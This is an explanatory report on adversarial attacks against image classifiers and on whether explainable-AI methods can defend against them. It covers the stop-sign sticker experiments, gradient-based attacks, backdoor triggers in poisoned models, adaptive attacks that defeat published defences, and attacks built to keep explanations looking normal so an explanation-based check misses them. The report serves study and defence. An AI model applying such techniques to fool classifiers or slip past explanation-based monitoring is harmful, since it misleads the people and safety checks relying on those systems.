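# Explanations of model outputs as a defence against adversarial attacks, and the difference between explanation and justification

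## Adversarial attacks and the kinds of explanation a model can give

An adversarial attack deliberately alters a machine-learning model's input so that its output is wrong. Researchers have studied these attacks most in image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. The alteration is often too slight for a person to notice. Methods from the neighbouring field of explainable AI describe what led a model to an output, for instance with a heat map of the parts of a photograph that most affected it or a sentence of reasons. Some researchers have proposed these explanations as a defence because they think the explanations may also reveal an attack. Critics reply that an explanation of how a model arrived at a label is different from a justification, which gives grounds for believing that the label is correct.

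Changes too small for a person to notice can alter how a model labels an image. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, gave a common image-recognition system a photograph of Healy Hall, a landmark of Georgetown University, and the system labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. He then adjusted the pixels using openly published techniques. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the system labelled the second one a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The confidence score was higher for the altered image, so it gave no sign of the error.

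### What counts as an adversarial example

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an input whose correct label is $y$, and $d$ for the attacker's change. The altered input $x+d$ is an adversarial example if

$$f(x+d)\neq y \quad \text{while} \quad \lVert d\rVert \le \varepsilon .$$

In an untargeted attack, the attacker accepts any wrong label, and in a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The limit $\varepsilon$ is needed because without it the attacker could replace a photograph of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign, and the new label would be correct.

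Researchers measure the size of $d$ in several ways. A digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue brightness as numbers from 0 to 255, and the most common benchmark limit, written $\ell_\infty \le 8/255$, lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. An $\ell_2$ limit instead caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly.

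Any such limit is a proxy for the condition that matters, that the correct label stays the same. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, include that condition in their definition, in which people do not notice the change, so the input's true class stays the same while the model's predicted class changes. A numerical limit can be too loose or too strict. In a small human study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that roughly 10 percent of the attacked images in a standard benchmark no longer fit their original label. Stickers on a stop sign exceed a limit of eight steps per pixel many times over, but a driver still sees a stop sign.

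An attacker usually finds $d$ by following the gradient, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that increases the model's error and how fast the error rises. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign attack, moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in that direction in a single step. Iterative attacks work better but need more computation, because they take many smaller steps and bring the image back within the limit after each one.

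*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes white-box attackers, who know the model's structure and weights and perhaps its training data, from black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Keeping a model's details secret gives it limited protection, because a black-box attacker can build a substitute model and find adversarial examples for it, which will often fool the original model too.

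### The stop sign experiment

The most familiar physical attack is a stop sign with a few black and white stickers, which a classifier reads as a speed limit sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) needed one fixed pattern that would work from all the distances and angles at which a camera on the road might view the sign. Attacks on stored images avoid this problem. They collected photographs of the sign under varied conditions, added synthetic changes of brightness and position, and searched for a single pattern that pushed the classifier towards "Speed Limit 45" on average over the collection. A mask confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti, and a penalty discouraged colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

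Their main target was a classifier that recognised 17 common US signs with 91 percent accuracy on ordinary test images. In the laboratory they photographed the stickered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away, and the classifier returned "Speed Limit 45" every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour. The attack succeeded in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames, whereas a clean sign was labelled correctly in every frame. A second classifier, trained mostly on German signs, classified the stop sign as "Speed Limit 80" in 80 percent of the laboratory positions. The scores were sometimes close; from five feet away at a 45-degree angle, the first classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a score of 0.37 and "Stop" a score of 0.31.

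No car acted on any of these outputs. The team built both classifiers, attacked them with full knowledge of their weights, and cropped each image to the sign by hand. The cropping matters because a vehicle needs a detector, which finds the sign in a busy scene before labelling it. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on the images and videos from the experiment, and both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues later reported that an improved version of their attack does fool detectors.

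Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tried three published sticker attacks, including Eykholt's, on four production car models from 2023 and 2024. They designed the stickers using publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' software. The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Both successes were on the same car, and one used Eykholt's method, which kept the car from displaying the stop sign in all three runs. The tests measured whether a car would miss a sign, not whether it would misread one, and took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons.

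The failures seem to be due partly to factors outside the classifier. Three of the four cars stored each sign they detected until they had driven past it, so an attacker trying to hide a sign has to succeed throughout the approach. The same memory would help an attacker trying to make the car detect a sign that isn't there, because one momentary success would be enough. Lohn adds that a misread stop sign need not cause a crash, because radar or laser sensors may detect crossing traffic and a human driver may override the car.

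Popular accounts tend to drop these limits. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a news release from DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes a self-driving car whose software took an altered stop sign for a 45 mph sign. The details suggest that this refers to Eykholt's experiment, which did not involve a self-driving car. The experiment showed that an attacker who knows a classifier can make it wrong consistently, from many viewpoints, with stickers that most people would take for vandalism. Wang's evidence suggests that such attacks so far seldom work against cars on the road, although they work reliably against some.

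### Why a defence must face an attacker who knows it

Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record, usually because researchers tested them against attackers who did not know about them. An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that anyone proposing a defence must attempt such an attack. It compares this to evaluating a model on its test data, because the attack should come after the defence is fully specified, and if the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack. It also recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that does best on it, since a real attacker needs only one that works.

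*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts what happened when outsiders applied this standard. Carlini and Wagner got past ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. Of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which disrupted the signal that gradient attacks follow but did not remove the model's weaknesses. Adaptive attacks got past all seven. The developers of later defences knew this history and attempted adaptive evaluations, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented thirteen of these defences. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated and must be tailored to each defence.

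The same standard applies to a defence built on explanations. An adaptive attacker would look for a change that alters the output but leaves the explanation looking normal, so a test in which the attacker ignores the explanation provides little evidence about security.

### Adversarial training and what it achieves

Adversarial training is the defence that has best survived this treatment. The developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. As a formula, with $\theta$ for the model's adjustable weights and $L$ for its error on one example, the developer solves

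$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert d\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to this image that does the most damage. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average of that damage low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the developer runs several steps of an iterative gradient attack on every batch of training images, which makes training much slower.

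Researchers report the result as robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The main public leaderboard, RobustBench, uses a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results in July 2026. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best listed model reaches 75.28 percent robust accuracy under the eight-step limit. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best figure is 62.12 percent under a tighter limit of four steps. The defence also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The same two models classify 93.6 and 78.8 percent of these correctly, compared with 99.5 and 91.0 percent for the best models trained without regard to attacks.

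The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere. The listed figures are also upper bounds, because AutoAttack is an automated test and an attack tailored to one model could lower its score.

More computing power will probably not close the gap on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* predicts that robust accuracy there will level off near 90 percent, about the same as human accuracy on those images, because some attacked pictures no longer look like their label. Reaching even that level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* points out a limit that is more serious for the stop sign case: robustness to one kind of attack does not carry over to another, so a model that withstands eight-step pixel changes may still be fooled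 by stickers. Some defences have mathematical guarantees, but these typically cover only changes smaller than those a person would already fail to notice.

### What the explanation methods compute

About a quarter of attacked images still fool the best CIFAR-10 model, so a second line of defence is desirable, and explanations are one candidate. Most explanation methods in use are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation for a finished model. The methods that matter for a defence are also local, in that they explain one output at a time rather than the model as a whole.

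| Method | What it computes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | How fast the score for a label changes as each pixel changes | A fine-grained, often speckled heat map |
| Grad-CAM | How much each region of a late network layer supports the label, with gradients as weights | A coarse heat map, usually a few blobs |
| LIME | A simple linear model of the classifier's behaviour on copies of the image with random patches hidden | The patches that count most for or against the label |
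| SHAP | Each feature's contribution to the output, averaged over all orders of adding the features | A positive or negative score for each feature |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would produce a different label | A statement or picture of what would have had to differ |
| Nearest training examples | The distance from the input to training images in the network's internal representation | A few similar training images with their labels |
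| Written rationale | A text that a language-generating model produces about the output | A sentence of reasons |

The first four yield attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A saliency map shows the attributions for an image as a heat map drawn over it. Vadillo and colleagues call saliency maps the most widely used explanations for images, but note that several studies have found them unreliable.

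Gradient saliency treats the model as if it were linear close to the input. If $f_c(x)$ is the score for label $c$ and $w$ is its gradient, then for a nearby image $x'$

$$f_c(x') \approx f_c(x) + w\cdot(x'-x),$$

and the pixels with large entries in $w$ are the ones that matter. Liu and colleagues observe that the same $w$ gives an attacker the most effective direction in which to alter the image, so the simplest explanation and the simplest attack draw on nearly the same calculation. Raw gradients are noisy. SmoothGrad averages them over many slightly varied copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black picture, to the real one.

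SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. In an invented example, a classifier gives "Stop" a score of 0.1 with no features visible, 0.3 with only the red colour, 0.5 with only the octagonal outline, and 0.9 with both. Red adds 0.2 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed second, an average of 0.3. The outline adds 0.4 or 0.6, an average of 0.5. The two contributions sum to 0.8, which equals the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With many features there are too many combinations to test, so the software samples them. Like LIME, this method needs only the model's outputs, whereas gradient saliency and Grad-CAM need access to its internals.

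Counterfactuals are more familiar from decisions about people. For example, a bank's model would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned more. Searching for a counterfactual means looking for the nearest input that gets label $c'$, which has the same mathematical form as a targeted attack. But a counterfactual is useful only if a person can recognise the change as a real difference, while an attacker prefers a change that nobody would recognise as one.

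Some example-based methods use networks that classify by comparing the input with stored prototypes, so the comparison is part of the decision. Others estimate which training images most influenced an output, and these may not be the ones that look most similar to the input. A rationale is a reason offered for one output, either as a marked part of the input or as a sentence. Written rationales are the easiest to read, but they are also the hardest to connect to the computation that produced the label.

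An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. People often confuse the two. Researchers can test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by covering the region that a heat map marks and checking whether the model's score falls, though the score may also fall because a partly covered image is an unusual input. They test plausibility by asking people or by comparing the explanation with one that a person has given.

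In the earlier example, the model labels a stickered stop sign "Speed Limit 45". A heat map concentrated on the stickers may well be faithful, and because stickers are an absurd reason for reading a speed limit, it could alert a defender to the attack. A sentence citing black digits on a white rectangle would be false, but it would sound plausible to someone who could not see the sign. Even the faithful heat map explains a wrong label, so faithfulness alone is not evidence that an output is right.

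## The case for explanations as a defence

A classifier normally gives a label and a confidence score, and an attack can corrupt both, as it did with the photograph of Healy Hall. A defender therefore wants some other sign of an attack. Research on detecting attacks is "far less mature" than research on performing them, according to Neal Ziring, technical director of the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate, quoted in an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The case for explanations is that they could provide that sign. Many attacks exploit patterns in the pixels that people do not use, so a faithful explanation of why a model labelled a picture of a university building as a triceratops ought to look odd.

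An explanation also gives the attacker more to do. Write $E(x)$ for the explanation of the model's output on $x$, and $S$ for the set of explanations that the defender accepts as normal. The attacker now needs a change $d$ that meets three conditions instead of two:

$$f(x+d)\neq y, \qquad \lVert d\rVert\le\varepsilon, \qquad E(x+d)\in S .$$

Any change that meets all three conditions would also have worked without the check, so the check adds no new way to fool the classifier and may block many existing ones. It can still do harm by rejecting good outputs or by making people trust the system more than they should. How many attacks still succeed depends on how closely the explanation is tied to the computation that produces the label. If an attacker can adjust the two separately, the third condition adds little difficulty.

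### Four ways an explanation might protect a system

Software could do the checking by computing an explanation for every input, comparing it with the explanations of ordinary inputs that received the same label, and raising an alarm when the difference is large. For instance, the heat map of the stickered stop sign might differ noticeably from those of real speed limit signs. This works only if attacks change explanations more than rain, dirt and odd camera angles do, even when the attacker knows about the check.

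The alarms also have to be worth acting on. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary inputs. Over a million inputs, it would catch 95 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Even a correct alarm doesn't give the system the right label, so a car that rejects its reading of a sign still has to decide whether to stop.

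The checker could instead be a person, who overrides the output when the reason given for it is absurd. This requires the explanation to be faithful, not just plausible. The person also has to know what a good reason looks like, and have the time to read the explanation and the authority to act on it. Time is a serious problem in the stop sign case, because a driver with time to study a heat map could look at the sign instead. The defence is better suited to an analyst who receives hundreds of flagged images and can examine only a few closely, although the analyst has less independent evidence about each one.

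Developers might also use explanations during training, so that nobody has to read them once the model is in use. They can penalise a model when its attributions fall outside the region that people marked as relevant, or build in facts, such as that stop signs have eight sides. An attacker would then have to alter the cues that people rely on, and people would be more likely to notice. Bo Li, a computer scientist then at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, argues in the CSET article for "design principles like explainability and human-style knowledge and reasoning ability". In the abstract of a talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Logic Inference*, Li also lists "knowledge enabled robust learning" among possible defences, with the aim of building systems that have robustness guarantees.

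This approach assumes that the model's weakness comes from cues that people ignore, and that the training changes which cues the model uses, not just how its explanations look. A network might learn to produce tidy heat maps while computing its labels much as before. Built-in knowledge adds another difficulty, because some component has to recognise the eight sides, and the attacker can attack that component too. The defence helps if fooling both parts consistently is much harder than fooling one.

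Finally, developers could use explanations to find weaknesses before attackers do. Li's remarks support this use most directly. She says that if developers design explainability in from the start, operators and defenders get tools for building defences, because they can trace which information triggered a prediction. But she describes doing this "if I know this prediction is wrong or has a problem", so the explanation helps to find the cause of an error that someone has already found by other means.

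This use is the least demanding of the four. Nobody has to read an explanation at the moment of decision, and a clumsy or slow method is good enough if it reveals a real flaw. Developers still have to look at the right cases and be able to fix what they find. Attackers can also use many of the same tools. Liu and colleagues noted an overlap between saliency and attacks, which is one reason to think that interpretability and robustness are linked, but the link helps any attacker or defender who computes the gradient.

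### What DARPA's explainable AI programme was for

DARPA funded a four-year programme on explanation, known as XAI. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal of enabling end users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. One of its examples is an intelligence analyst who must decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, even though such algorithms raise many false alarms and their accuracy can drift as the data change. Another is a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous system on future missions, perhaps in conditions it was not designed for.

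These problems all involve unintentional errors. The technical part of the call does not mention attacks or deception, so resistance to attack was not a stated aim of the programme. Someone who wanted appropriate trust would presumably also want it under attack, but DARPA did not ask the teams to show that.

The agency suggested three strategies in its call. Teams could modify deep networks so that they learn features people can understand, or use models with a simpler or more causal structure. They could also treat a finished model as a black box and fit an approximate, explainable model to its behaviour, as LIME does. For this third strategy, the agency said it might be possible to use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. Such a story could satisfy a user without being faithful to that reasoning, and it would be a poor way to spot an attack.

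Gunning managed DARPA's explainable AI programme, and Aha led its evaluation team. Their 2019 article, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describes how the programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems, a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory as independent evaluator. The article mentions deception once, in passing. Gunning and Aha write that users must explore a system's behaviour in boundary cases, including the ways in which deep networks "can be spoofed", to judge when to trust it.

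Gunning and Aha thought it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but held that the real test was whether explanations helped people. They planned experiments with four conditions:

- people do a task with the explainable system, but see no explanations;
- people do it with an explanation for every output;
- people do it with partial explanations, to find out which features matter;
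- people do it with a leading system that cannot explain itself.

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. Comparing them with the last shows whether making the system explainable reduced its performance. The evaluators planned to measure users' satisfaction, how well users could predict the system, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to rely on the system and when not to. The last measure is the most relevant to defence, but it tests resistance to attack only if some of the inputs are attacks. A diagram in the article also describes the explanation as one that "justifies" the system's recommendation, which critics deny.

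### What the programme reported

In the July 2021 DARPA slides *1. Explainable AI (XAI) 2. Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*, Turek reports that 12,700 people took part in the XAI programme's user studies. About 10,800 worked through a study on their own, for instance on a crowd-work website, and researchers guided the other 1,900.

According to Turek, users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. This finding matters most here because a defence has to help when the output is wrong. If it holds generally, it is good support for having a person check the reasons.

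This finding is weaker support for security than it first appears. The slides give no effect size and do not present the errors as the work of an attacker, who, unlike a system making ordinary mistakes, can select errors that have convincing explanations. The preference for explanations is little evidence about protection either way, because people may like an explanation and still accept a wrong answer.

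In one medical study, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained a classifier of collapsed lungs to radiologists by showing them examples chosen to teach how it decided. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. This is a success for a programme that aimed to make systems understandable, but a defence needs more, because a user can predict the model's output for an image and still not know whether the patient has a collapsed lung.

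The programme also produced a method in which software, rather than a person, examines the explanation. Guided Zoom, from the University of California, Berkeley, compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence that the model relied on in training, and can correct the label when the two do not match. Turek's slides report these accuracies on three sets of images whose classes look very similar:

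| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% |

The gains are modest, but they show that an explanation can contain information that the label alone does not. They apply to ordinary errors, such as mistaking one aircraft variant for another, and not to attacks.

The closest thing to a security result came from Carnegie Mellon University's work on poisoned classifiers. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with a model before it goes into use, often by corrupting the training data. The model then behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a small coloured patch, appears in the image. The Carnegie Mellon tool lets a person generate adversarial examples for a suspect model, look for patterns in them that could be the trigger, and test whether a candidate trigger makes the model's predictions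 go wrong. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated systems alone. The work also showed that an approximate trigger is enough, so people other than the original attacker could exploit a poisoned model.

This is good evidence for giving such tools to developers and inspectors. It is harder to apply to the stickered stop sign, where the model may contain no planted trigger and the attacker alters only the input. The method uses explanations to choose where to look, then tests the model's behaviour to determine whether the classifier is sound or poisoned, so nobody has to judge that by whether an explanation looks right or wrong.

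Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), whose company Charles River Analytics led one of the eleven XAI teams, concluded that explanations need to be "highly tailored to their scenario". An explanation that helps an analyst prune false alarms may therefore be the wrong one for noticing an attack, which is another reason to be cautious about applying XAI's results to other settings.

### GARD, a separate programme against deception

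In February 2019, when XAI still had more than two years to run, DARPA opened a second programme with the call *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019). In DARPA's announcement, programme manager Hava Siegelmann said the field had "rushed ahead" with machine learning while paying little attention to its vulnerabilities. DARPA asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a testbed for comparing them. The call covered poisoned training data and physical changes such as stickers on a street sign.

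The technical part of this call does not propose explanations as a defence. It measures success by the model's accuracy under attack, with no user involved. If $N$ is the accuracy of an undefended system when nobody attacks it, $P$ its accuracy under attack, and $M$ the accuracy under attack with the new defence, the main score is

$$\frac{M-P}{N-P},$$

the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 percent and a defence brings it back to 66, the score is 56/80, or 0.7. For images, DARPA set targets above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. By the same formula, the best ImageNet model on the public leaderboard would score about 0.68, assuming that the attack takes an undefended model from 91.0 percent to zero. GARD's own scenarios were different, so this gives only a rough sense of how ambitious the last target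 was.

DARPA also ruled out methods that focus solely on detecting attacks, reasoning that detection may be a useful part of a defence but "does not fully address the problem". This rule would exclude a program that only flags strange explanations. Such a program could still qualify as part of a larger defence, such as one that switches to another sensor after an alarm.

The separate programme suggests that DARPA was not counting on XAI to solve the problem, though it does not prove that the agency thought explanations useless against attack. Neither programme's evaluation would have tested the proposal's central claim. XAI's measured what explanations did for people but did not call for attacks. GARD's did, but it measured only models. A direct test would compare how well people or software, with and without explanations, withstand an attacker who knows what explanations they will see.

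GARD's most tangible products were tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a testbed that runs attacks under repeatable and adjustable conditions, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that Armory uses. Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against physical attacks and noise patterns and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, according to budget documents.

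## Why an explanation is not a justification

Critics of explanation as a defence think that even if a programme like XAI made AI systems fully understandable, we would still not know which outputs to believe, because a person can understand exactly how a model reached a wrong answer. An attack makes some outputs wrong, and a defender with an explanation but no justification still has to find out which outputs are wrong.

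### Two questions behind the word "why"

People often confuse explanation with justification because they use "why" to ask for both. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) describes a related distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew between "how come?" and "what for?". Someone who asks why planets are spherical wants to know how physics made them that way, while someone who asks why ball bearings are spherical wants the designer's reason. Similarly, someone who asks "Why did the car read 45?" may want the steps of the calculation or reasons to think the limit really is 45.

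When people explain themselves, one sentence often serves as both an explanation and a justification. A driver who says she stopped because she saw a stop sign is describing what caused her to stop. She is also giving her passenger good evidence that there was a stop sign, mostly because the passenger knows that people rarely misidentify stop signs and that the driver has no motive to lie. Nobody has comparable knowledge about a classifier under attack, so the same sentence on a car's display is much weaker evidence.

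Miller takes the technical version of the distinction from a 2017 survey by Or Biran and Courtenay Cotton. In their terms, a model is interpretable to the degree that an observer can understand the cause of its decision. A justification explains why a decision is good, but doesn't necessarily describe the process that produced it. A loan decision might be good because it is lawful or fair, while for a program that reads road signs, a good output is a correct one.

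*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), similarly distinguishes explanation accuracy, which is close to what this report calls faithfulness, from decision accuracy, which is whether the system's judgement is correct. A system can have either without the other. However, the paper defines an explanation broadly, as evidence, support or reasoning related to an output or a process, so supplying independent evidence for an output would also count as explaining it. People sometimes disagree about whether explanations protect anyone because they mean different things by "explanation".

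Another of their principles, "knowledge limits", is closer to a defence. A system should recognise cases it was not designed for, such as a picture of an apple given to a classifier of bird species, and should operate only when it is sufficiently confident. An adversarial example can get past both requirements because it looks like an ordinary input and can produce high confidence, as the altered photograph of Healy Hall did.

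The gap between explanation and justification is older than deep learning. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the XAI programme, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) write that the first explainable systems, in the 1970s and 1980s, were designed to put their internal goals and strategies into words. These systems worked from explicit rules. Suppose a medical one contained the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". Printing that rule would show a doctor exactly how the program reached its conclusion, which most heat maps don't do. But even with a program this transparent, the doctor would still need medical evidence from outside it to know whether the rule was any good.

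Mueller and colleagues also describe the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of social problems with algorithms. One of these problems has the same form, in that people may understand how an algorithm works and still want to know how its decisions are consistent with a legal or moral code.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, observe that most explanation methods describe how a model works rather than how the world works. They propose trusting an explanation more when several methods agree on it, but warn that all the methods can agree and still be wrong, and that researchers usually have no correct explanation to check them against. Even a faithful explanation would not be enough for a defender, because it would describe the classifier rather than the sign, which is what the driver needs to know about.

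*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) uses "justification" to mean an organisation's defence of using a model at all, for everyone it affects, rather than a defence of a single output. Part of that defence is the model's reliability, which experts can establish from its track record without seeing inside it. A good record on ordinary inputs is a reason to believe the model's output on another ordinary input, but a much weaker reason to believe its output on an input that an attacker chose because the model gets it wrong.

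### A faithful explanation of a wrong answer

A small invented classifier shows how an explanation can be exactly right about a model whose answer is wrong. The classifier looks at 100 features of a picture and multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, which is either $+0.1$ or $-0.1$. It adds up the results to get a score:

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{100} w_i x_i .$$

A positive score means "Speed Limit" and a negative score means "Stop". Each feature's attribution, $a_i=w_ix_i$, is the amount it adds to the score.

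Suppose every feature in a picture of a stop sign is $+1$ or $-1$, and that 48 features have an attribution of $+0.1$ and 52 have $-0.1$. The score is $4.8-5.2=-0.4$, so the classifier correctly answers "Stop".

An attacker now raises every feature with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every feature with a negative weight by 0.1. This is the fast gradient sign attack, because the gradient of a linear model is its list of weights. Each change raises the score by $0.1\times0.1=0.01$, so a hundred changes raise it by 1.0.

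| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features favouring "Speed Limit" | 48, each adding 0.10 | 48, each adding 0.11 |
| Features favouring "Stop" | 52, each subtracting 0.10 | 52, each subtracting 0.09 |
| Score | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Output | Stop | Speed Limit |

If the change is too small to turn the sign into a different one, the new output is wrong. The explanation of this wrong output still passes the usual test of faithfulness, because the attributions sum exactly to the score and setting any feature to zero changes the score by exactly that feature's attribution.

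The explanation also gives little sign of the attack. No attribution has changed by more than 0.01, and each feature still favours the same label, which for most of them is "Stop". A heat map of the attributions would look almost the same, and a gradient saliency map would be identical, because it shows the weights and the attacker hasn't changed them. A counterfactual wouldn't help either. Changing the label meant moving every feature by slightly more than 0.04 before the attack and slightly more than 0.06 after it, so by this measure the wrong answer looks more secure than the right one did.

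The effect grows with the number of features. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. If the weights were the same size, an attacker could change each number by about 0.0033 to raise the score by 1.0, and each attribution would change by only about 0.0003.

The features in the example all start at exactly $+1$ or $-1$ to keep the arithmetic simple, so a value of 0.9 would stand out. In real data, ordinary variation would hide a shift that small. Deep networks are also not linear, and an attack may change their attributions much more than in the example. The example shows only that an explanation can be faithful when the output is wrong, without any trick or flaw in the explanation method.

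### Counterfactuals with no data behind them

An explanation would be stronger if it had to be connected to examples whose labels are known to be right. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) propose such a requirement for counterfactuals in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*. They worry that a classifier may have small pockets where it assigns a label without any training data to support it. A search for the nearest input with a different label can land in one of these pockets. The resulting counterfactual would be true of the model, but it would give a doctor an explanation that matches no existing medical case.

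Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual "justified" if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example with the same label, and the model's label never changes along the path. To test this, they sampled many points around individual data points, out to the closest correctly classified training example of another class. They then checked which samples with the other label they could link to training data by a chain of small steps.

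Depending on the data and classifier, between 29 and 81 percent of the points Laugel and colleagues studied had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. The highest figure came from data on criminal reoffending. These figures overstate how common the problem is, because a point counts even if only one nearby counterfactual is unjustified. The average share of nearby counterfactuals that were unjustified ranged from 0.05 percent, on a standard set of flower measurements, to 26.6 percent on the reoffending data. Laugel and colleagues also ran three published counterfactual methods on the points at most risk. Between 63 and 100 percent of the counterfactuals these methods produced were justified.

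This is a useful check on an explanation, but "justified" here does not mean that there are grounds to believe the output. All the inputs that the 100-feature classifier labels "Speed Limit" form a single region with no gaps. A straight line from the altered stop sign to any correctly classified speed limit sign stays inside that region, so the altered sign counts as justified even though its label is wrong. The same may be true of more complicated models. Laugel and colleagues remark at the end of their paper that their ongoing experiments suggest adversarial examples satisfy the definition, but they give no figures.

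### The driver and the sign

Suppose a car displays a reason for every road sign it reads, and for the stickered stop sign it shows "Speed Limit 45, because of black digits on a white rectangle". If the driver can see the sign, she can read it herself and doesn't need the reason. If she can't see it, perhaps because a lorry is in the way, she has nothing to check the reason against.

A rationale protects the driver only if it gives her information she lacks and she can tell whether that information is true. Circumstances that meet one condition tend to rule out the other, but there are exceptions, and a rationale might be worth having in those cases. For example, the driver may be able to see the sign but not be looking at it. She may have missed the sign but know that she is on a residential street. She may also have seen the car do something without knowing which sign, if any, it was reacting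 to.

Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, discuss a case of this last kind. Researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on the middle of the 3 on a 35 mph sign at a test site. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Unlike the stop sign experiment, this test involved a real car acting on a wrong reading. Atakishiyev and colleagues point out that a passenger might not understand the sudden acceleration. If the dashboard displayed "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating", the passenger might realise what had gone wrong and press an emergency stop button.

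This seems right, and it is an exception to the argument. The car's output is an action, and the rationale reveals a claim about the world behind that action, which a passenger can judge. But she has to judge it using her own knowledge, such as having seen the 35 or knowing that no such road has a limit of 85. The message would help far less if the attacker had changed 35 to 45. The message also gives only the car's reading of the sign, without explaining how the car reached it, and the Tesla's head-up display already showed that reading. A display of intermediate outputs could provide this protection without any of the explanation methods that researchers have proposed as defences.

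A driver may also have too little time to act on an explanation. The longest distance in the laboratory part of the stop sign experiment was 40 feet, which a car travelling at 20 miles per hour covers in about 1.4 seconds. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite research on drivers who had either four or seven seconds' warning before taking back control from an automated car. Those given four seconds reacted faster but took over less well. A driver who must read an explanation, doubt it, look for the sign and then brake has a harder job than one who only has to respond to an alarm.

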